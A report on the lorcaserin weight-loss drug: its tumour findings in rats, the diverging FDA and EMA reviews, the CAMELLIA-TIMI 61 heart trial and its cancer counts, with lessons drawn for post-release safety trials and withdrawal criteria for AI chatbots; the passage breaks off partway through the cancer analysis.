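# The withdrawal of lorcaserin and what it offers for safety trials and withdrawal criteria for deployed AI models

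## Lorcaserin's approval and the trial it was required to run

Lorcaserin (brand name Belviq) is a weight-loss drug that reduces appetite. Arena Pharmaceuticals developed it, and Eisai distributed it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 2012 on condition that its maker run a large trial of heart safety. The trial found no added risk to the heart, but cancer was slightly more common among people taking the drug than among those not taking it (7.7% against 7.1%, by the FDA's count). In February 2020, the FDA asked Eisai to take lorcaserin off the market.

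Like drug companies, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models release products after limited testing, and some harms may appear only once very large numbers of people have used a product. The lorcaserin files record how a regulator handled that problem, including a 2012 decision to leave cancer out of the trial's stated outcomes although rats given the drug had developed tumours.

### How the drug works, and how well

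Lorcaserin activates the 2C type of receptor for serotonin, a chemical that cells use to signal to one another. These receptors are mainly in the brain, and people who take the drug tend to eat less and feel full sooner. Arena had reason to target only this receptor because two older diet drugs, fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, had damaged patients' heart valves. Researchers attributed the damage to activation of the 2B receptor on heart tissue. At the approved dose of 10 milligrams twice a day, lorcaserin does not appear to activate that receptor, according to the FDA (2012).

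The evidence that lorcaserin worked came from three trials that randomly assigned nearly 8,000 obese or overweight people to the drug or a placebo for one to two years. Everyone also received advice on diet and exercise. Over the first year, people on lorcaserin lost more weight than those on placebo, by an average of 3 to 3.7% of body weight. Among people without type 2 diabetes, about 47% of those on lorcaserin lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 23% of those on placebo. Among people with diabetes, the figures were 38% and 16%.

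Draft FDA guidance from 2007 gave a weight-loss drug two ways to qualify, according to BioCentury's *Advisory committee votes in favor of lorcaserin* (2012). Either the average weight loss had to exceed that on placebo by more than 5% of body weight, or at least twice as many people had to lose 5% of their weight on the drug as on placebo. Lorcaserin fell well short of the first test and narrowly passed the second. Its small benefit mattered throughout the review because it could outweigh only a small risk.

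### Tumours in rats and the refusal of 2010

Arena applied for approval on 18 December 2009. The application included a two-year study of rats given 10, 30 or 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily, alongside controls given no drug. Companies run such studies because two years is most of a rat's life, long enough for cancers to develop, whereas trials in people usually end too soon. Rats on lorcaserin developed more tumours of several kinds than the controls did. About 37% of control females had a fibroadenoma, a mostly benign breast growth, compared with 83%, 85% and 68% of females on the low, middle and high doses, according to a memo in the FDA's *Other Review(s)* (2012), a collection of internal documents from the approval. Pathologists also reported malignant breast tumours (adenocarcinomas) and, in males, brain tumours (astrocytomas).

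Regulators call this a safety signal, meaning evidence that a product may cause harm, but not enough to show that it does. A company can answer a signal from animals by showing that the tumours arise through a mechanism that does not operate in people. It can also argue that the tumours arise only at exposures well above those in patients. The usual measure is the exposure margin, or safety margin, which is the level of drug in the animals at the highest dose that caused no extra tumours, divided by the level in patients at the recommended dose. A margin of 24 means that rats had no extra tumours at 24 times the human exposure.

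Arena argued that lorcaserin caused breast tumours in rats by raising prolactin, a hormone that stimulates breast tissue. MDedge reported at the time that FDA reviewers thought the data insufficient to support this, although the trials in people had shown no imbalance in cancers.

The agency put the question to its Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose votes do not bind it. In September 2010 the panel voted 9 to 5 against the drug on its benefit-risk balance, meaning whether its benefits outweigh its harms for the intended users. Members accepted that lorcaserin met the 2007 criteria, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel rebuffs lorcaserin* (2010), but most found the effect too modest to justify the possible risks. They worried about the breast tumours in rats and about trials that had left out people with other illnesses such as diabetes.

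The FDA refused to approve lorcaserin on 22 October 2010. According to GEN's *FDA Details Requirements for Approval of Arena and Eisai's Obesity Therapy Lorcaserin*, the agency's letter cited doubt over how pathologists had classified breast masses in female rats, an unsettled relation between dose and adenocarcinoma, and brain tumours with no known mechanism and no clear safety margin. The agency wanted an account of every slide behind the breast tumour figures, and it wanted independent pathologists to re-read all the breast and lung tissue from the female rats. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA issues complete response letter lorcaserin* reported that the FDA might ask for more studies in people if Arena could not ease the concern about tumours.

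### The second application

Five pathologists re-read the slides without knowing which rats had received the drug. They classed a smaller share of the tumours as malignant at every dose than the original report had, according to BioCentury's *Arena preclinical data*. In their reading, the rate of adenocarcinoma in females exceeded the control rate only at the highest dose.

Arena reapplied in December 2011 with these results, new receptor data and the trial in people with diabetes. Amy Egan, deputy director for safety in the FDA division that handled the drug, summarised the evidence in a June 2012 memo. The margin for adenocarcinoma was now 24, which Egan thought sufficient. For brain tumours it was 70, based on drug levels in the fluid around the human brain and spinal cord. For fibroadenoma it was under 7, which Egan treated as no margin, but she now accepted prolactin as a plausible mechanism.

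Heart valve disease was a greater concern. Ultrasound scans in the three trials had found it slightly more often on lorcaserin than on placebo, with a relative risk of 1.16, meaning that the share of people affected was 16% higher. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects compatible with the data at a stated level (usually 95%), ran from 0.81 to 1.67. Lorcaserin might therefore have reduced the risk slightly or raised it by as much as two thirds. The FDA had told Arena to rule out a 50% increase, which required an upper limit no higher than 1.5. Statisticians call this limit a noninferiority margin, the largest increase in risk that a trial must rule out before the product counts as acceptable.

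Lorcaserin missed that margin, as Pink Sheet's *Lorcaserin Advisory Committee Will Again Be Weighed Down By Safety Concerns* (2012) pointed out two days before the panel met again. The FDA approved it anyway, relying on an argument about mechanism and a promise of more data later instead of the threshold fixed in advance. Egan described the risk as theoretical, reasoning that the drug hardly acted on the 2B receptor at normal doses and that the difference in valve disease was not statistically significant.

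The panel had taken much the same view on 10 May 2012, when it voted 18 to 4 for approval with one abstention. According to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval for Weight Loss Drug Lorcaserin* (2012), members discussed the cancer risk at length but did not seem troubled by it; the main obstacles were valve disease and other heart problems. They thought a study after approval could answer the open safety questions, according to the title of Pink Sheet's *Lorcaserin Safety Questions Can Be Answered In Post-Market Study, Panel Tells FDA*.

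The FDA approved lorcaserin on 27 June 2012 and required its maker to carry out six further studies, known as postmarketing requirements. Four concerned children and adolescents, one called for tests in young rats, and the last was the heart trial. Under the FDA's label, anyone who had not lost 5% of their weight after 12 weeks was to stop taking the drug, because further treatment was unlikely to help. That autumn, FDA reviewers wrote of lorcaserin and a second new diet drug, "The FDA acknowledges that there is more to learn about these drugs." RAPS's *FDA Reviewers Explain Agency's New Obesity Drug Paradigm in NEJM* (2012) summarised their article.

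### The European assessment

Arena had also applied to sell lorcaserin in the European Union, where the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) committee for human medicines came to the opposite view. The EMA's *Assessment report Belviq* (2013), dated 17 January, listed the rat tumours as a "major objection", a deficiency that rules out approval until it is resolved, and called the overall balance of benefits and risks "currently negative".

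Its list of tumours was longer than Egan's, which had covered the breast and the brain:

| Tumour | Where the excess appeared |
|---|---|
| Breast fibroadenoma (benign) | Both sexes, every dose |
| Breast adenocarcinoma (malignant) | Males from the middle dose, females at the high dose |
| Schwannoma, a tumour of the nerve sheath (malignant) | Males: 2 at the middle dose, 9 at the high dose |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (malignant) | Males: 4 at the middle dose, 5 at the high dose, none in controls |
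| Astrocytoma, a brain tumour | Males, middle and high doses |
| Fibroma under the skin (benign) | Males, every dose |

The rats had also developed liver and thyroid tumours, but the European assessors discounted these. Lorcaserin speeds up certain liver enzymes in rats, and drugs that do so are known to cause these tumours in rodents through a mechanism that does not apply to people. The assessors found the prolactin explanation less convincing, because lorcaserin raised the hormone far less than a comparison drug did, and in the cases where regulators had blamed prolactin for tumours, the increases had been larger and had lasted longer.

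The assessors were also dissatisfied with the exposure margins. For schwannoma and squamous cell carcinoma, the highest dose without extra tumours was 10 milligrams per kilogram, and rats on that dose had less than five times a patient's exposure. Even this margin was probably overstated, because lorcaserin is 4 to 14 times less active at the rat's 2C receptor than at the human one. If the tumours arise through that receptor, a rat needs more drug than a person for the same effect. A fivefold margin shrinks to 1.25 when divided by 4 and to about 0.36 when divided by 14, and at 0.36 patients would get a stronger effect than the rats on that dose. Nobody knew whether the receptor played any part, and the assessors counted that uncertainty against the drug.

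The safety margin for brain tumours depended on the method used to estimate the amount of lorcaserin in the human brain, which nobody had measured directly. An estimate from spinal fluid put the level in rats on the 10-milligram dose at about 67 times the human level, close to the 70 in Egan's memo. An estimate from blood, using a worst-case ratio of brain to blood levels, put it at 3.4 times. The EMA did not know which method was right and declined to rely on the larger number.

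The trials in people were too small and too short to settle whether lorcaserin caused tumours. The EMA reported 7 breast tumours among people on lorcaserin and 5 among people on placebo. It compared the groups using a hazard ratio, which is the tumour rate on lorcaserin divided by the rate on placebo over the follow-up, where 1 means no difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 5.09, so the data were compatible with anything from preventing most breast tumours to increasing their rate fivefold. The assessors saw no imbalance in tumours overall but noted that two years might not be long enough for one to emerge.

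The FDA and the EMA reviewed much the same rat data but differed over how to handle the uncertainty. Egan was satisfied once the re-read slides and the spinal-fluid estimate produced large margins for the malignant tumours the memo covered. The EMA wanted a convincing mechanism or a secure margin for each type of tumour, and treated the lack of both as evidence of risk. It also valued the benefit less, because its guidance gave more weight to a 10% weight loss, which only about 22% of people without diabetes achieved on lorcaserin, against 9% on placebo. The EMA wanted its questions answered before approval, while the FDA was content to learn more afterwards.

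The EMA objected to lorcaserin over psychiatric effects and heart valves as well as cancer. Its January report listed outstanding issues and recorded some unease about the tumour objection, because lorcaserin does not damage genes in standard tests and no measure had yet been taken against such a compound based on animal cancer findings. The committee planned to consult its specialists on the point. It never gave a final verdict because, as *A Systematic Review of the European Rapid Alert System* notes, the company told the agency in 2013 that it was withdrawing its application.

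### Why the FDA ordered a heart trial

Some earlier diet drugs had harmed the heart. Makers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine in 1997 over valve damage, and sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that caused heart attacks, left the American market in 2010, during the lorcaserin review. Other weight-loss drugs were withdrawn because of strokes, high blood pressure in the lungs or suicidal thoughts. None of the withdrawals that RAPS lists was for cancer. Gaffney (2012), in *US Regulators Approve First Obesity Drug in 13 Years*, adds that at least one advocacy group had urged the FDA to reject lorcaserin over its risks to the heart.

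The evidence also had a gap, because most people in the approval trials had a low or moderate risk of heart disease, while many likely users would have a high one. In its form for the required trial, the FDA argued that only a long trial in high-risk people could show how the drug affected their rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The FDA added repeated heart scans to follow up the valve question. The final report was due at the end of 2018, six and a half years after approval.

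The FDA's power to require such studies was fairly new. Before 2007 it could compel studies after approval only in particular cases, such as studies in children, and otherwise relied largely on companies' promises. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of that year let it require a study to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to look for an unexpected serious risk where the data indicate that one is possible. The agency must first consider the side-effect reports that doctors and patients send in, then its own surveillance system, then observational or laboratory studies. It can require a clinical trial only if all of these are insufficient.

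Those three purposes did not limit the FDA to studying the heart, and one of its epidemiologists, Christian Hampp, suggested looking at breast cancer too. Hampp reviewed three outlines from Arena for studies of fibroadenoma in women on the drug, all based on medical records, insurance claims or surveys. In a memo of 29 May 2012 in the FDA file, Hampp found them weak. Fibroadenomas are common, and doctors often do not biopsy them in young women. A label that mentioned the rat findings might also lead doctors to examine women on lorcaserin more often, and so to find more lumps whether or not the drug caused any. Hampp doubted that a mostly benign condition needed a study at all, but recommended that if the FDA was going to require a heart trial, it consider adding breast cancer as an outcome. Assigning patients at random, with neither they nor their doctors knowing who took the drug, would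 remove much of the bias in the other designs.

Hampp also wanted follow-up for breast cancer to continue after the trial ended, because the disease is slow to appear. For slow harms, the choice of analysis also matters. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that occur while people are taking the product. A whole-follow-up analysis counts all events in everyone assigned to a group, including people who stopped taking the product. If a tumour begins during treatment and a doctor finds it two years after the last pill, only the whole-follow-up analysis will include it.

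The FDA did not adopt Hampp's proposal. In a June memo, Egan referred valve disease, serotonin toxicity, psychiatric effects and problems with memory and attention to the heart trial for further study. The memo's only sentence on cancer described the margins for astrocytoma and breast adenocarcinoma as adequate. The form that defines the trial, signed two weeks later, lists no cancer outcome. The proposal would have helped only in part, because it covered only breast cancer, and the cancers later found to be more frequent on lorcaserin included those of the pancreas, bowel and lung. But it would have committed the trial to a planned search for at least one cancer.

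### How developers release AI models

AI models reach the public by a different route. A developer trains a model, releases it, and usually replaces it with a new version within months. In this report, a deployed model is a particular version that people outside the developer can use. Many developers keep the model on their own servers and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface. These developers can change the model for everyone at once or carry out a rollback, which means replacing a deployed version with an earlier one. They can also run something close to a randomised trial by setting up a holdback group, users chosen by chance to stay on the earlier version while others get the new one. Other developers publish open weights, which means they put the model's numerical parameters online for others to download and run, and they cannot recall the downloaded copies.

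Before release, developers commonly test a model's abilities and try to provoke it into harmful behaviour, sometimes with help from outside testers, and many publish a summary of the results. This tends to take weeks or months, compared with two years for a rat study. In the United States and the European Union, no regulator has to approve a general-purpose model before it goes into use, although an AI product that counts as a medical device does need clearance. An agency therefore normally has no application to refuse, as the FDA did in 2010, and no approval to attach a required trial to, as it did in 2012. Any obligation to study or withdraw a deployed model has to come from some other law or from the developer. The obligation can take the form of a withdrawal criterion, which is a condition set in advance that obliges the developer to restrict or withdraw the model if it is met.

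## Designing a safety trial for a product already in use

CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, the heart trial that the FDA required in 2012, ran from January 2014 to June 2018. Eisai paid for it and designed it with the TIMI Study Group, academic heart researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The trial enrolled 12,000 people at 473 sites in eight countries, according to the main results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Bohula, Wiviott and colleagues, 2018). Half took lorcaserin and half a placebo. Throughout the trial, American doctors could prescribe the drug and patients were buying it.

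A developer testing a deployed model must also decide what question to ask, whom to compare, which outcomes to record, how many people to enrol, how long to follow them and who should hold the data.

### The question

No trial can show that a drug carries no risk to the heart, so the FDA set a limit. Eisai had to rule out a 40% increase in the rate of major cardiovascular events (heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease), which meant a noninferiority margin of 1.4 for the hazard ratio. If lorcaserin passed, the investigators would then test whether it prevented a wider set of events that also included heart failure, hospital stays for unstable angina and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

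A noninferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the company. When researchers look for a difference and find none, their trial may have been too small to detect one. In a noninferiority trial, a small sample works against the company because the confidence interval is wide and likely to extend past the margin.

The investigators recruited people at high risk of heart attack. Participants had a median age of 64, were overweight or obese, and had either diagnosed artery disease (about three quarters of them) or several risk factors for it. Because such people have more heart attacks and strokes than most dieters, the trial could collect enough events within a few years. However, its results apply less directly to younger and healthier users.

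A similar question for an AI model would specify the harm, the users, the comparison and the margin. A developer might ask whether a new version of a chatbot raises the weekly share of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning by 20% or more compared with the current version. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put that share at about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown such signs, and a 40% increase would have added 540,000. The margin for a product this widely used has to reflect the number of people exposed as well as the risk to each.

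### The comparison group

In CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking lorcaserin. Both groups could join the same programme of diet and exercise advice and phone a dietitian as often as they liked. The drug was therefore the only planned difference between the groups.

There is no placebo for a chatbot, because people can tell whether it is answering their questions, so researchers have tried various substitutes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either playing word games or talking to a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported a stronger wish for social contact after one and two weeks.

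A trial's result can depend on what the comparison group uses instead of the product. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant did, and about as much as a human stranger did. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

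A fair safety trial compares a model with what users would have if the decision went the other way. For a developer deciding whether to release a new version, that is the current version. For a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a model, it is whatever people would use instead, which might be a rival chatbot, a search engine or nothing.

When AI takes over part of a professional's work, the fair comparison is usually with the existing service. The survey *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes such a trial in medical teaching at Sun Yat-sen University in China. Researchers randomly assigned 77 interns to two weeks of ChatGPT-assisted instruction or to standard bedside teaching. Both groups had the same cases and instructors.

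### Holdback groups and staged releases

A holdback group, made up of users kept on the old version, is the closest thing to a placebo group that a developer can easily set up. Both groups use the service over the same weeks, so a holiday or an alarming news story affects them equally. Users don't need to know which version they have, although some will notice a change in tone. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can include hundreds of thousands of people at little extra cost.

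But this design measures only the difference between two versions. If both encourage unhealthy dependence to the same degree, the trial will show no difference. Small increases can also build up over a series of releases. Suppose a developer compares each version only with the one before, and each raises the rate of some harm by 10%, too little for the trial to detect. After seven releases, the rate would be almost double the original (1.1 to the power of 7 is 1.95). Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the drift, but the developer would have to keep the older version running and leave some users with an outdated product.

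Developers can also release a model to one region or institution at a time. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, list staged rollouts among the last steps before broad release of a health product, along with pilots and silent "shadow" trials, in which a model runs in the background and nobody acts on its output. A staged release is a randomised trial only if the developer randomises the order of the sites. If a company starts with its most enthusiastic hospitals, any later difference may be due to the hospitals rather than the model.

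Staged release suits schools and hospitals, where colleagues share tools and a mixture of versions would be hard to manage. Researchers can use outcomes that the institutions already record, such as exam results or readmissions. The main weakness is timing, because more sites use the new model each month and any general change over that period can look like an effect of the model unless researchers adjust for it. No comparison group remains once the last site has switched, so a harm that takes a year to develop could also go unnoticed.

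### Assigning different kinds and amounts of use

Drug researchers often compare several doses, and a few teams have done something similar with chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's replies invited friendship. They altered the internal activity of an open-weights model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotion and talk about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks.

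People who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version. Emotional health was the same in both groups, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary) and a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. That interval rules out all but a very small average effect. The trial is weaker evidence on whether daily use is better or worse than almost none, because people were not randomly assigned to daily use or to the second study, in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once.

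*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to nine groups, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the estimated differences from text were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one.

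The adjustment weakens that result because the assigned mode itself affected how long people talked: an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. When researchers adjust for something the treatment changed, they are no longer comparing the groups as randomized.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much to use it, from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no control group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, and the researchers pointed out that holidays or the season could explain it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, loneliness fell over the semester in the control group too, though more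 slowly than among students given the app. Without that control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the entire fall.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of AI assistants by taking them away. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The 14-day group also met more people in person. Mood and general wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups.

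This design suits a product already in wide use, because researchers will find fewer and fewer people who have never tried it. New users may also react differently from established ones. In this trial, the break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

The result still needs repeating. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those in the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the control group, and fewer of them dropped out before the final survey (14% against 26%). About 19% of those who finished the 14-day break had used AI during it. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found.

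### Outcomes

In CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, a central committee reviewed the main outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in. Doctors can disagree over whether an episode was a heart attack, and a reviewer who knows that a patient was on the drug may be more likely to blame the drug.

The investigators also kept a list of "adverse events of special interest", harms they wanted to record but had not sized the trial to measure. The list included psychosis, suicidal thoughts and cancer, with a separate entry for fibroadenoma, the benign breast growth seen in the rats. Because cancer was on the list, the heart trial recorded the cases that later led to lorcaserin's withdrawal. The review *From diabetes to tumor growth* reports that heart safety trials of one class of diabetes drugs also recorded cancers as events of special interest, but that none was large enough to establish whether the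 drugs affect cancer risk.

Participants stopped taking their pills at a rate of 12.0% a year on lorcaserin and 12.7% on placebo, mostly by choice and not because of side effects. By the end, more than a third of each group had stopped. Bohula and colleagues used a whole-follow-up analysis for heart events. For most other harms, including cancer, they used an on-treatment analysis, which suits quick side effects such as dizziness better than slow diseases. At the end, they knew whether 97.4% of participants were alive, whereas Zhao and colleagues lost a fifth of theirs within three weeks.

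An AI trial needs the same division between a few planned outcomes and a longer list of harms to record, which might include delusions, loss of skills and bad medical decisions. Researchers would miss some of these harms if they looked only at what people do with the product. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes an experiment with 275 participants in which people with either of two AI tools did better on an exercise than people without AI. On a supervised test without AI, neither group had learned more than the controls (differences of −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations).

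A developer's main evidence of harm to mental health is its users' conversations, which are too numerous for people to read. OpenAI uses automated tools to search for signs of distress and accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. Clinicians could review the flagged conversations without knowing which version of the model was used, as the committee did for heart attacks. They would disagree on some cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether its models' responses to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also refines its definitions over time and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A trial would need to fix its definitions and detection tools at the start and apply them to both groups.

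Even a perfect detector would count what people say to a chatbot, not what happens to them. If a new version seems more sympathetic, more users may tell it about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the flagged share although nobody was worse off. A colder version could lower the share by discouraging people from confiding in it. Surveys or health records from at least some participants would help show whether users' mental health had changed or only their willingness to confide.

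### The number of people

The precision of a heart trial depends mainly on the number of events, and having more participants makes those events accumulate faster. With two equal groups, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the total number of events. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to shift the estimate.

Suppose that lorcaserin has no effect on the heart, so that the true hazard ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to fall below 1.4, which means that the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors below ln 1.4. For a harmless drug to pass 95% of the time, the distance from 0 to ln 1.4 has to be 1.96 + 1.645 standard errors. Solving for d gives:

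d = 4(1.96 + 1.645)² / (ln 1.4)² = 4 × 13.0 / 0.113 ≈ 460

Bohula and colleagues give the same figure. The 95% chance of passing is the trial's statistical power. About 2% of participants had a major cardiovascular event each year, so 12,000 people would produce 460 events in a little under two years.

At the interim analysis, there had been 242 major cardiovascular events on lorcaserin and 241 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.20), so lorcaserin met the FDA's standard. By the end of the trial, the totals were 364 and 369, and the hazard ratio was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.14). The investigators could therefore rule out an increase in risk of more than about 14%, a much stricter standard than the FDA had set. They found no benefit either. In a wider set of cardiovascular events, there were 707 cases on lorcaserin and 727 on placebo (hazard ratio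 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07).

The trial was less informative about heart valve disease, the FDA's main worry in 2012, because its size had been set for a more common outcome. Among patients who had heart scans at the start and after a year, 30 of 1,624 on lorcaserin (1.8%) had new or worse valve disease, compared with 22 of 1,646 on placebo (1.3%). None of these patients had symptoms. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results did not rule out a rate 1.4 percentage points higher on lorcaserin, about double the placebo rate.

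For an AI model, suppose that a developer counts the users who show a serious warning sign in a given week. It wants 90% power to detect a rise at the two-sided 5% level, meaning that if the versions were equally safe, it would wrongly find a difference in either direction 5% of the time. The number of users needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users showing the sign on the old version and p₂ the share on the new one. If p₁ is 0.15% and the new version raises it by 20%, p₂ is 0.18%. The formula then gives 10.51 × 0.003295 / 0.0003², or about 385,000. Other assumptions give different sizes:

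| Weekly share on the old version | Relative rise to detect | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 20% | 385,000 |
| 0.15% | 10% | 1.47 million |
| 0.07% | 20% | 825,000 |
| 1.5% | 20% | 38,000 |

The 0.15% figure matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimates for signs of suicidal planning and, separately, for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%. The last row assumes the developer recruits people at ten times the usual risk, as the lorcaserin investigators did by choosing people with heart disease.

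OpenAI could easily run trials of this size, since two groups of 1.47 million would make up about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Academic researchers could not, and the trials they have run so far are too small to measure rare harms. If 0.15% of users show a given warning sign each week, only one or two people in a trial of 981 would show it in any week. This is one reason such trials measure loneliness or attachment, which can be scored for every participant.

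The numbers in the table also hold only if every flagged case is real. If half the flags are false positives, equally common in both groups, a true rise of 20% will appear as a rise of only 10%. The developer would then need 1.47 million users in each group instead of 385,000.

Staged releases also need more people, because users at the same institution tend to be similar. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users at each institution and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 1,000 users per institution, a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the number required.

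### Duration

The number of heart events determined how long CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 ran, and the median follow-up was 3.3 years. That was long enough to show that the drug's effect on weight partly faded, which a one-year trial would have missed. After one year, people on lorcaserin had lost an average of 4.2 kg and people on placebo 1.4 kg, a difference of 2.8 kg. At 40 months, the losses were 4.0 kg and 2.1 kg, a difference of 1.9 kg.

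A trial also needs to run long enough to detect slow harms. The review *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer* concludes from the lorcaserin case that trials need longer follow-up to assess cancer properly. The number of heart events is a poor guide to how long follow-up should last, because a trial can record enough heart attacks to assess heart risk well before most tumours caused by a drug would appear.

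The developer of a popular chatbot could collect enough warning signs in a week, but the harm may take longer to develop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Four weeks with a warm version increased people's wish for AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for 14 days felt more competent and independent than the controls, but this difference appeared only in the survey two weeks after the break ended.

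An AI trial should therefore have a minimum length as well as a target number of events. Developers replace models so often that people followed for a year would usually use several versions.

### Who holds the data

Eisai collected the data in CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 and then gave the raw database to the TIMI Study Group, which did all the analyses for the main paper. An academic wrote the first draft, although five authors worked for Eisai. This arrangement made it harder for the company to choose a flattering analysis, but it offered less protection against errors or omissions in the data the company had gathered.

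AI developers hold even more of the evidence. A developer knows which version each person used, keeps the conversations and usually builds the tools that search them for signs of harm. Four of the eleven researchers on the trial by Fang and colleagues worked for OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues worked without a developer and relied on surveys, their browser extension and usage records that participants agreed to share. Of the 442 people who took part in the final survey, 326 supplied those records. Working independently in this way limits a trial to hundreds of people, far too few to detect the rare harms in the table.

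A developer could follow the lorcaserin model by giving an outside group the flagged conversations and the list of who received which version, then letting that group run the analysis. The group would also need data the developer lacks, such as hospital records, because the developer may never learn that a chatbot user was hospitalised. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect developers to monitor the model itself while the organisations that adopt it monitor safety in use, and they warn that data held in separate places may limit both kinds of monitoring.

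Publishing the analysis plan in advance is an easier safeguard. Zhao and colleagues registered a plan to compare scores at the beginning and end of the break, but their main analysis also used all the surveys in between. They disclosed the change and reported that the two methods gave similar estimates. Readers can judge such a change only if the original plan is public.

### Consent

Everyone in CAMELLIA-TIMI 61 gave written consent, and an ethics committee approved the trial at each site. The academic chatbot trials followed similar rules. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial explicitly agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data and received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

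Written consent is harder to get from a holdback group of a million people, and requiring it changes who takes part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 1,250 who qualified, and participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The people who rely most on AI may have been the least likely to accept, but they are the people a safety trial most needs.

How much consent a trial needs should depend on what it adds to ordinary use of the product. If the developer would be content to offer either version to everyone and collects no extra information, a clear notice and a way to opt out may be enough. The developer should get users' explicit agreement if it surveys them about their mental health, links their data to medical records, or has specific reason to suspect that one version is harmful.

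The hardest case for a holdback group is a new version that the developer expects to be safer. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Keeping a random group on the older version would have measured the benefit more reliably, but those users would have received answers that the company believed to be worse. A developer could limit the holdback to a few weeks and immediately move anyone who showed signs of danger to the newer version. Analysts would still count that person in the group they were randomly assigned to.

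## Reading a harm the trial was not designed to find

In their main 2018 paper on CAMELLIA-TIMI 61, a trial of 12,000 people, Bohula and colleagues listed cancer in 215 people on lorcaserin and 210 on placebo. The FDA later reviewed the same trial and counted cancer in 462 people on lorcaserin and 423 on placebo. The two teams had used different rules for when to count a cancer.

### Two counts of the same cancers

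Bohula and colleagues used an on-treatment analysis for cancer, which left out people whose cancer appeared after they had stopped taking their pills. The FDA (2020) counted cancers over the whole trial and found 520 in 462 people on lorcaserin and 470 in 423 people on placebo. The groups did not appear to differ in the first months, but the gap widened the longer people took the drug. The agency estimated one additional cancer for every 470 people treated for a year.

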